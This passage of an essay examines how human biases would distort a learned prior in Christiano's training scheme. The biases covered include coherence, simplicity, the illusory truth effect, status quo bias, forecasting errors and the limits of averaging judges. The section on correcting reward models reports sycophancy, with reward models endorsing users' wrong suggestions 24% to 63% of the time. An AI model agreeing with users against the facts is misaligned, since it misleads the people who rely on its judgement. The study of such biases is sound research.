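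People can find one set of statements more coherent than another that is equally probable. Suppose one person committed a crime. Two witnesses who both name John seem to agree more than two who say "John or James" and "John or Mary". But each pair of statements implies that John did it, so the two pairs are equally probable.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no measure of coherence can always show which set of claims to believe, other things being equal. They imagine three independent and equally reliable witnesses, who each report one claim. The table shows the probability, before any witness reports, that a given number of the three claims are false.

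| False claims | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Let x be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. Each false claim makes the three reports less likely by a factor of x. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the probabilities in a row of the table, the probability that all three claims are true after the reports is

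a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

With good witnesses (x = 0.1), the probability that all the claims are true is 61% for Set A and 65% for Set B. With poorer witnesses (x = 0.5), it is 17% for Set A and 15% for Set B. Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in Set A. Poorer witnesses could easily make two, and Set B had a 70% chance of containing two false claims before the witnesses reported. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more believable at some level of witness reliability. Bovens and Hartmann think their weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

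Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with a different argument. Suppose two witnesses pick the same man from a line-up, and each either knows who did it or chooses at random. If each has a 50% chance of knowing, the probability that the man is guilty is 93% in a line-up of ten and 89% in a line-up of three. If each has only a 10% chance of knowing, it is 33% in the line-up of ten and 47% in the line-up of three. Agreement is more striking in the longer line-up, but whether it makes guilt more probable than agreement in the shorter one depends on how likely the witnesses are to know who did it.

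Both results are meant to cover every definition of coherence, though *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) suggests several ways for defenders of coherence to avoid them. The results make it doubtful that a project could calculate a coherence score for each Z and use it to work out how much of people's preference for coherent hypotheses to keep, but they don't imply that people are wrong to have that preference.

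### Simplicity

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) measured people's preference for simple explanations with a puzzle about an alien who has two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When people didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% preferred the single disease. This is reasonable, because having two diseases is usually less likely than having one.

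Lombrozo then gave 144 students the number of aliens with each disease, so they could work out which explanation was more probable. In another experiment, 108 students watched the test results of individual aliens instead of reading numbers. The table shows how many chose the single disease at four of the ratios Lombrozo used.

| Probability of one disease compared with two | Read the numbers | Watched the cases |
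|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

About two in five people chose a single disease as the explanation even when two diseases were ten times more probable. Lombrozo estimated that people who read the numbers favoured the single disease by a factor of about four, or 1.4 nats, beyond what the numbers justified. For people who watched the cases, the factor was about two. The numbers already reflected how unlikely it is to have two diseases at once, so people were in effect counting this against the two-disease explanation twice.

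These estimates assume that the share of people who choose an explanation equals the probability they would give it. Lombrozo also asked for the most "satisfying" explanation, which need not be the most likely one. At a ratio of 2 to 3, 61% chose the single disease when asked which explanation was most satisfying and 46% when asked which was most likely, but the difference could be due to chance. Telling people how many aliens had both diseases had a much larger effect, reducing the share to 17%. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they haven't been told how likely the more complicated explanation is.

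The preference also affected people's memory of the evidence. At the ratio of 1 to 2, people who had watched the cases and chosen the single disease estimated afterwards that 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8%. The true figure was just under 7%.

People who judge a scientific theory have no such frequencies, so simplicity deserves some weight. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists arguments that preferring simple hypotheses leads to more accurate inferences, better predictions and more efficient learning. The training scheme needs such a preference because a complicated hypothesis can fit chance patterns in the data. If the search can add ten yes-or-no details to Z, it has 1,024 versions to choose from, and one may fit D well by luck. Dividing the prior equally among the versions lowers each one's score by 6.9 nats, or 0.7 nats per detail, which makes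 a lucky fit much less likely to win.

People may penalise complexity more than this. If they subtracted an undeserved 1.4 nats for every extra cause, a true theory with ten more causes than its rival would lose 14 nats and need about 280 observations, each worth 0.05 nats, to recover them. This extrapolation is a guess, because nobody in Lombrozo's experiments had to consider more than two causes.

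The preference also depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for simplicity in problems like the one about the alien, a modest one when two causes together produced a single effect, and a preference for complexity in a third kind of problem. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the data, and complexity as a sign that it fits the data well. Both are sensible rules of thumb, but the training scheme already measures fit separately, so it would count fit twice if people rate a complicated Z as more plausible because they expect it to fit well.

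### Familiarity

Repeating a statement makes people more likely to think it is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found the illusory truth effect even for statements that contradicted what people knew, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. They tested people's knowledge after the experiment to identify who knew better. They also compared two accounts of how people decide. In one, people rely on fluency only if they search their memory and find no answer. In the other, fluency can determine their answer before they use what they know. The second account fitted the data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory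 Truth Effect* (2025) has since reopened the question of how knowledge and fluency interact.

Some psychologists doubt that repeating a statement makes people believe it, rather than just rate it as true in an experiment. A prior learned from those ratings would include the effect of repetition whether or not people believed the statements.

Familiarity is often a good guide to truth, since people probably hear more true statements than false ones about everyday matters. But as with Lewis's witnesses, repetition is good evidence only if the sources are independent, and in the training scheme they would not be. A search usually makes small changes to its best candidates so far, so a rater may read the same claim in dozens of versions of Z. If each reading makes the claim seem truer, the ratings will rise, the search will keep the claim, and raters will see it again. Retraining the model on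 fresh judgements would then strengthen the error, unless the judgements came from people who had not seen the claim before.

### Typical text in preference data

People who rate AI answers also seem to like familiar text, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They measured an answer's typicality as the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) that a pretrained language model gave it. The dataset they used had separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, so they could find 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same question and were rated equally correct.

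Within these pairs, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Each standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplied the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two language models was used to measure typicality. Going from one standard deviation below the average to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some of this effect may not be bias, because equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Conventional wording can be clearer, and clarity is a good reason to call an answer helpful.

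The effect is 0.35 to 0.39 nats per standard deviation, so seven or eight observations providing 0.05 nats of evidence each would offset a difference of one standard deviation. A search through a million candidates could find one about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, which would gain up to 1.9 nats if the effect continued at the same rate. This is less than the effect of story order on the mock jurors, but enough to decide between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

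Training can strengthen the preference. Suppose a reward model adds α times an answer's log probability under the original language model to the answer's score, and a penalty of strength β keeps the trained model close to the original. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that, among equally good answers, the trained model will produce each one in proportion to its original probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, an answer that was twice as common as another becomes four times as common. This narrows the range of answers, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that in practice some models produce answers that are too varied instead. It also notes that a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly can still favor typical answers, and that more preference data would not remove this bias.

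Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The same request could help a search find less conventional hypotheses, but people would still rate them lower for being unconventional.

Reward models also respond to a narrower kind of familiarity. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, the study compared the probability assigned by one language model with the typical probability assigned by nine others. This comparison removes any general preference for common text and leaves only what is distinctive about one model's style.

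The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some correlations were negative, so the reward models penalised certain styles and rewarded others. The result therefore does not confirm typicality bias, but it suggests that if several language models proposed hypotheses in a search, Prior(Z) might score one model's candidates higher because of their style.

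Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting some doubt. Christiano wanted Z to state its uncertainty, but a learned prior with this flaw would favour confidently worded hypotheses over ones that did so.

### Why these preferences are hard to correct

A computer can detect the conjunction fallacy without knowing the truth, because the fallacy breaks a rule of probability, but overrating simple explanations need not break any. Suppose a simple explanation should have a probability of 20% and two complicated rivals should have 40% each. A person who overrates the simple one by a factor of four relative to the rivals will give it 50% and the others 25% each. These figures add up to 100%, and the person can apply every rule of probability to them correctly.

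Varying the order or wording of Z, or whether a rater has read it before, would reveal errors caused by presentation, but not a consistent preference for one kind of content.

Removing the preferences altogether would do more harm than good. If simplicity were the only criterion, the rule about white pixels might score higher than the rule about wolf-like dogs, since it mentions only one feature. A prior that ignored whether a hypothesis fits familiar facts would lose the judgement that makes human priors worth learning.

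Fein and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they tried to correct reward models by editing their internal activity. For a bias such as length, they found the direction in that activity that separated long answers from short ones, and removed it. This worked reasonably well for length, expressions of doubt and, in most of the models, the order of the options. It did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Reducing this also made them less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems. The researchers also class sensitivity to writing style as too complex for this method.

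It would be better to measure how much weight each preference deserves. Suppose raters compared pairs of old theories, where we now know which one was right, and preferred the simpler theory 80% of the time when it was right only 60% of the time. Their log odds for the simpler theory would be about 1 nat too high on average, and the system could subtract that much. Raters would have to be unfamiliar with the theories, or they might remember which one won. The same problem makes a preference for familiar theories almost impossible to test this way, because theories often become familiar by turning out to be right.

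### Judging statements apart from their story

If a good story misleads people, showing them its statements one at a time and asking for a judgement after each might weaken its influence. In the experiments in *Explaining the Evidence*, people who gave a single judgement at the end of a case behaved as the story model predicts. People who gave a judgement after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adjusting a running total.

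Lombrozo's result with the joint probabilities is also encouraging, but nobody can calculate a joint probability from separate judgements of each statement alone, because those judgements don't include how the statements are related.

Judging a statement alone can also hide what it means for the case. In the O. J. Simpson trial, the prosecution said that blood got onto Simpson's socks during the murders, and the defence said that the police planted it. Someone told only that there was blood on the socks could not tell which side this favoured. Adding up separate judgements leaves out log C, where C is Shogenji's measure of coherence, and so leaves out the sound part of people's preference for coherence. It also leaves out simplicity, which is a property of the whole explanation rather than of any one statement in it.

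Having raters judge each sentence separately does not reduce the illusory truth effect, which researchers first found with single statements. It may even strengthen the effect, since a rater who sees a sentence without its context has little to judge it by except how familiar it sounds.

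## Expecting things to stay as they are

People who find a statement plausible because it is familiar may find a familiar future plausible too. Christiano illustrates the training scheme with the task of forecasting the next few years from the last few, so a tendency to predict too little change would affect the answers the scheme is meant to provide. Psychologists have studied "status quo bias" since the 1980s, but most of their experiments test what people prefer, so evidence of errors in prediction has to come from other research.

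### Preferring the present and predicting it

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose between several new investments. Others read that the inheritance already included one of the investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. Students chose an option more often when it was already in place. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if two options were equally popular when neither was in place, 59% of students would choose the existing one when one was. With four equally popular options, the existing one's share would rise from 25% to 38.5%. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans and found the bias in three of them.

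These people were making choices, and someone can prefer to keep an old investment while still predicting its returns correctly. The preference would distort a learned prior only if raters confused what they liked with what was likely. One of the original questions comes closer to a judgement of fact. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. But a predecessor's decision is some evidence of what the town needs, so being influenced by it isn't necessarily a bias.

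People also tend to assume that things are good because they exist or have existed for a long time. The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall call these assumptions the existence and longevity biases. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* reports that people rated acupuncture more highly the older they believed it to be, and enjoyed a painting more if they thought it was old. Enjoying an old painting doesn't affect a forecast, but believing that a treatment works because it is old does, since it raises Prior(Z) for any hypothesis Z in which the treatment works. A treatment's age is some evidence that it works, since people may abandon useless treatments, but doctors practised bloodletting for many centuries.

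Expecting no change is also often correct. Suppose a parliament has a 2% chance of repealing a certain law in any month. A bet that the law will still be in force next month has a 98% chance of winning. The chance that the law survives for five years is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, so the same bet over five years usually loses. People who habitually expect no change can therefore be right about most months and still be wrong about the next decade.

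### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, with figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

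| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The specialists' odds on the Olympiad were four times the superforecasters', a difference of 1.4 nats.

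An event with a probability of 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone does not show that anyone was biased. The four results together look like stronger evidence of bias, but they weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If the superforecasters' figures were right, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 had the results been independent, but 2.3% if an AI good enough to win gold was certain to do well on the other three tests. The superforecasters may have made one mistake about language models that affected all four forecasts.

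A repeated error is better evidence of this bias than a single one. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the true score was far above what most of them thought likely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters underestimated progress again. They had seen the first year's results, so their second error is harder to blame on bad luck.

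### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters in the same tournament also made errors in the opposite direction. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

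In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also compared people with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

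So the tournament is not evidence of a general bias towards predicting too little change. People may expect most technologies to advance at a moderate pace, which is too slow for AI and too fast for carbon capture. Or they may have made separate mistakes about the two fields. Thirty-eight questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Showing that forecasters expect too little change would take a record of many unrelated possible changes, with the questions chosen before anyone knew the answers. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 such changes a 10% chance. If they are right, about 10 should happen, give or take 3, so 20 would be strong evidence that they expect too little change. With only four questions, two or more changes would happen about 5% of the time even if the 10% forecasts were right. The record would also have to include slow-moving fields, because a collection of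 famous surprises would make forecasters look too cautious. There is now fairly good evidence that superforecasters expected too little change in AI, but not that forecasters expect too little change in general.

### Growth and persistence

A more specific error, exponential growth bias, may explain part of what happened with AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people tend to expect change to follow a straight line even when a quantity grows exponentially, by the same percentage in each period. The paper's example is the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has doubled about every seven months.

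Suppose a model can complete tasks of up to one hour today, and seven months ago the limit was half an hour. Someone who extends this as a straight line adds half an hour every seven months. After seven months they expect 1.5 hours when the doubling trend gives 2, a fairly small error. After 35 months they expect 3.5 hours, but the trend gives 32. But no quantity keeps doubling forever, and the first few doublings don't show when it will stop. Someone who predicts less than the trend may have a good reason to expect a slowdown, so a low forecast shows exponential growth bias only if the person believed the doubling would continue.

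People can also expect a temporary situation to last too long. In experiments by Afrouzi and others, people saw a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. The series tended to return to its average, so only a fraction ρ of any departure was likely to remain at the next step. People gave the latest number too much weight, as if ρ were higher than it was, and their long-term forecasts were more biased than their short-term ones. To see why the horizon matters, suppose ρ is 0.5 but someone believes it is 0.8. After one step, they expect 80% of a departure to remain instead of 50%. After five steps, they expect 33% instead of 3%.

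When Bini and colleagues gave this task to language models, the large models estimated ρ almost correctly in short-term forecasts, while the smaller ones made errors like people's.

### Whether language models lean towards "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found the same. It also found that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded. In a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the models showed both biases and people showed neither (PsyPost,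 *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Comparing models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both biases came from training the models as chatbots.

This is evidence about what models think people should do, and a model could advise against every action while predicting the future perfectly. The lean towards "no" is more relevant, because forecasting questions often ask whether something new will happen, but it may have nothing to do with change. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" in English whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". A researcher can distinguish a bias against change from a preference for the word "no" by asking both "Will parliament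 repeal the law?" and "Will the law stay in force?" A model that expects too little change will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while a model that favours the word "no" will answer "no" to both.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The models did no better than chance when asked whether a given advance would happen by a certain date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "yes", three other models favoured "no", and DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced.

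All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, with a median error of between four months and just over two years. The models could be expecting too little change, but the way the researchers chose the questions could also produce this result. Suppose an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. A forecaster who knows this will give a median estimate of five years. If the test includes only advances that came within the first two years, they will have taken one year on average, and the forecaster will seem to be four years too late.

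The same problem affects a result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). For events that did happen, language models mostly gave lower probabilities than prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. A model that moved all its forecasts closer to 50% would do this too, and would also give higher probabilities than the markets to events that did not happen. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), events that models rated as likely happened less often than the models predicted, which is closer to the opposite of a lean towards "no".

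Some models may be biased more towards good outcomes than towards things staying as they are. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models were too optimistic, and two of Anthropic's were too pessimistic. All of the models correctly repeated probabilities stated in the scenario, so the bias appeared only when they had to work out a probability themselves. An optimistic model will overestimate the chance of a change that improves things and underestimate the chance of a disastrous one.

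The most direct test of whether calling something the status quo affects a model's beliefs found no clear effect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked recent models how likely it was that one of two everyday options was better for someone. Jhang told them that one option was the current one, that chance had decided which, and that switching was free. None of the planned tests confirmed that calling an option current changed the models' answers, whereas advice from someone who knew the person's circumstances changed them a lot. The status quo effect could still be too small for these tests to detect. Jhang also notes that one earlier study found that models preferred change on average, while another found that they preferred the status quo.

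Taken together, these results don't show that language models generally expect too little change, though training on human judgements could still teach them to.

### Why past data would not correct it

Suppose that under one hypothesis a trend in AI continues for five years, and under another it stops next year. The two match on everything that has happened so far, so they fit D equally well, and their relative probability depends only on Prior(Z). If the first hypothesis should get a probability of 20% and people give it 2.3%, as the superforecasters did for the Olympiad, its log odds are 2.4 nats too low. In earlier examples, a few dozen observations could outweigh an error of that size, but here the only useful observations are in the future.

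People can also make the error after accepting the right hypothesis. Even if Z includes the claim that the length of tasks doubles every seven months, they still have to work out what it implies for each case. The cases in D have known answers, and many may involve intervals short enough that a straight line is almost right, but the cases in D* may be years away. The table continues the example of the one-hour task.

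| Months ahead | Doubling | Straight line from recent growth | Steeper straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 35 | 32 hours | 3.5 hours | 6 hours |

The last column shows what can happen when the search compensates for people's error. If every case in D is seven months ahead, a hypothesis that exaggerates the growth rate could lead people to draw a steeper line and forecast all of D correctly. That hypothesis would then score higher than the true one, which people apply too cautiously. But at 35 months, their forecasts would still be too low by a factor of more than five, and the last model would learn those forecasts.

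A tendency to expect too little change causes only small errors over short periods in stable fields, because little changes there. It causes the largest errors in forecasts about a future that differs from the past, which are also the forecasts that most need a human prior.

### Reference classes, trends and scores

In reference-class forecasting, a person starts from a base rate, found by counting how often similar past cases turned out a certain way.

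As with the dog near the sled, someone has to choose a base rate. Suppose that of 20 earlier tests that were hard for AI, models mastered 12 within three years, and that of 50 bold predictions about new technology, 5 came true on time. Someone forecasting the Olympiad could start from 60% or from 10%, which differ by 2.6 nats, more than the 2.4-nat error the method was supposed to correct.

A sensible reference class can also lead to a wrong forecast. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain kind of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief without worsening its side effects. The model answered "no", partly because such a specific finding had a low base rate. That was reasonable, since most findings that anyone could describe in such detail never appear, but the study's questions came from findings that had appeared.

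Extending a trend requires less judgement, and in the tournament it did at least as well as the combined forecasts of 169 people. A program could calculate what a trend implies for each case, which would remove exponential growth bias from the arithmetic. Raters could see the result before judging a hypothesis and explain any large departure from it. Someone would still have to decide whether to extend the quantity itself or its growth rate, and extending a trend cannot predict a turning point. Adding a fixed amount of expected change to every human forecast would be worse than either method, because it would have made the forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture even less accurate.

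Scoring forecasts against outcomes would show which fields need a correction and how large it should be. Averaging more forecasts would not show this, because it doesn't remove an error that most forecasters share. Steinhardt's contest suggests that feedback helps some people, since the machine-learning researchers improved after a year.

But three years after the tournament, more than three quarters of its questions still had no answer and could not be scored. Short-term results are also a poor substitute for long-term ones, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to their views about risks later in the century.

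One way to avoid the wait is to ask about past events whose outcomes the forecaster doesn't know. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* does this with AI systems, giving them 1,417 questions and a fixed collection of 15 million documents to search. The most accurate system differed from the others mainly in looking for its own blind spots and considering rare, extreme events. Raters could do both before judging a hypothesis. Testing people on past events is harder, because nobody can control what they already know, and the events they don't remember probably didn't change the world.

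A learned prior may have to rely on judgements about the largest changes before anyone can score those judgements. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while specialists gave 9%, a difference of 2.3 nats. A learned prior trained in 2022 would have depended heavily on which group supplied the judgements.

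## What averaging many judges can correct

The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Any weighted average of the two lies between them. Averaging can therefore cancel errors only when some judges' estimates are too high and others are too low.

A formula shows how much it cancels. Suppose N people estimate the same quantity. Let the bias be the size of the error they share, the noise the standard deviation of each person's random error, and ρ the correlation between any two people's random errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The mean squared error of the average is

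bias² + noise² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The part in brackets comes from the variance of the sum of N estimates, which has N terms of noise² and N(N − 1) terms of ρ × noise². Averaging divides this variance by N². Only the (1 − ρ)/N part shrinks as more people join.

Suppose the bias is 10 percentage points and the noise is 20. One person's judgment is typically wrong by √500, or about 22 points. The average of a hundred independent judgments is wrong by about 10 points, nearly all of it bias. If the noise in different people's judgments has a correlation ρ of 0.3, the average of a hundred is wrong by about 15 points. The average of ten would be wrong by about 16, so adding the other ninety people reduces the error by only about 1 point.

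People's errors can be correlated even when they have no overall bias. People who learned from the same textbook may all overrate one hypothesis and underrate another. These errors might average to zero over many hypotheses, but asking more readers of the same textbook about one hypothesis won't correct the shared error.

This limits how much averaging can protect the search for the best Z. In an earlier example, random errors of 1 nat gave the candidate with the largest error out of a million a gain of about 4.9 nats. If a hundred people judged every candidate independently, that gain would fall to 0.5 nats. If their errors were correlated with ρ at 0.3, it would still be 2.7 nats. A bias towards a whole family of hypotheses would keep its full size in both cases.

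### Averaging inside the learned prior

A model trained on many people's judgements already averages them. If it predicts numerical ratings and training penalises the squared error, its best prediction is the mean rating. Several people don't have to rate the same hypothesis, because the model can learn from ratings of similar ones. A project with plenty of judgements would therefore gain little from averaging them separately.

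With Barnes's comparisons, the model learns what share of people prefer each hypothesis. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a share p into a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). If 85% of people prefer the longer statement about Linda, it scores 1.7 nats higher than the shorter one.

Training a model on which hypothesis people choose treats agreement as if it were strength of opinion. Suppose almost everyone finds one hypothesis very slightly more plausible than another, and 95% choose it. The model learns a difference of 2.9 nats, a factor of 19, although nobody thinks the difference is that large. Random disagreement keeps the learned difference down, so removing it before training can make the exaggeration worse. If 60% of people prefer a hypothesis, a model trained on their individual choices learns a difference of 0.4 nats. If people vote in groups of eleven and the model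 is trained only on the majority verdicts, the hypothesis wins in 75% of groups and the difference grows to 1.1 nats. A project should therefore train on individual answers and ask some people how much more plausible they find the hypothesis they chose.

### Voting and discussion

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, is the classic argument for majority votes. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. The theorem also implies that the majority is almost certain to be wrong if each voter is more likely to be wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right.

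| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 15% | 6% | 0.3% | Almost never |

In the original two-statement version of the Linda problem, 15% of students answered correctly. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) point out in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* that modern versions of the jury argument assume each member is an ideal Bayesian.

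Groups that talk before deciding can do better or worse than this. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed research on 15 biases in individuals and groups. They found fewer than 30 studies, with only one study for each of seven biases. Discussion worsened bias somewhat more often than it reduced it, but there was no general pattern. Groups committed the conjunction fallacy more often than individuals when most individuals were wrong, and less often when most were right.

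Kerr and colleagues explain the mixed results by how groups reach decisions. On matters of taste or opinion, the side with more members usually wins, so discussion works much like a vote. On a simple mathematics problem, one member who finds the answer can often convince the rest. If 15% of people know the answer, a random group of eleven has an 83% chance of including at least one of them, but a majority vote in such a group would be right only 0.3% of the time. Results for pairs and trios discussing the Linda problem fell between what a majority vote would produce and what would happen if one correct member always convinced the rest.

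A group member can convince the others with a wrong argument if they accept it. Kerr and colleagues note that a group may treat an answer as obviously right because of a belief its members share, even if logic doesn't support the answer. If 15% of people know a persuasive but false argument, a group of eleven has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. Few arguments about a new theory of protein folding will be as conclusive as a proof in arithmetic, so a group judging such a theory would probably follow its majority.

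Group discussion can also strengthen people's existing tendencies, including base-rate neglect. *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments* reports an experiment in which groups neglected base rates even more than individuals did. When the evidence about the particular case came from an inaccurate source, individuals neglected that evidence instead, and groups neglected it even more.

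Majority decisions magnify a bias most when the case is close. Suppose something irrelevant, such as a defendant's appearance, raises each juror's chance of voting guilty by 10 percentage points. If the evidence is strong and that chance rises from 80% to 90%, the chance that a majority of eleven jurors votes guilty rises only from 99% to almost 100%. If each juror's chance rises from 45% to 55%, the chance of a guilty majority rises from 37% to 63%. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) draws a similar conclusion from Kerr's model, which predicts that juries resist such influences better than individual jurors only in relatively extreme cases. A vote would therefore protect least against bias in a learned prior when hypotheses fit the data about equally well, which is when the prior has the most influence.

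### Crowds that stayed biased

A crowd of sports bettors can share a bias even though they have money at stake and quickly learn whether they were right. In American football, people can bet against a point spread. If the favourite has a spread of seven points, a bet on it pays only if it wins by more than seven. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, ran a season-long experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000 against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The crowd still bet on favourites more often than on underdogs, even when people knew about the disadvantage.

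The bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the way fans explained their successes and failures reinforced intuitive choices. Expertise may not help much either. A post on Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, reports that academics at the Wharton business school all picked significantly more favourites than underdogs when predicting against the spread.

The bias disappeared when the crowd estimated how many points one team would win by. People may choose a favourite because it is the better team, without thinking enough about the spread, whereas estimating a margin makes them consider how much better it is. Changing the question corrected an error that a larger crowd would have repeated. This is a concern for a learned prior built on comparisons, because "which hypothesis is more plausible?" also asks people to choose. Asking some people how many times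 more plausible one hypothesis is than the other would show whether the two kinds of question give different answers.

### How much forecasting error is noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Bias, Information, Noise* how much averaging might reduce forecasters' error. They used data from four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Their model divides the error into bias, noise and missing information.

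Removing all the noise would have improved typical forecasters' scores by about 50%, removing the bias by about 25%, and giving them complete information by another 25%. Some forecasters had taken a course that warned them about base-rate neglect, confirmation bias and overconfidence. The course improved individuals' scores by about 7%, but nearly all of this came from reducing noise, and reducing bias contributed under 1%. Only working in teams clearly reduced bias, perhaps because team members had instructions to question each other and avoid groupthink.

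Most groups in these tournaments overestimated the chance of change, while superforecasters underestimated it when forecasting AI. A correction based on these tournaments would therefore have made the AI forecasts worse.

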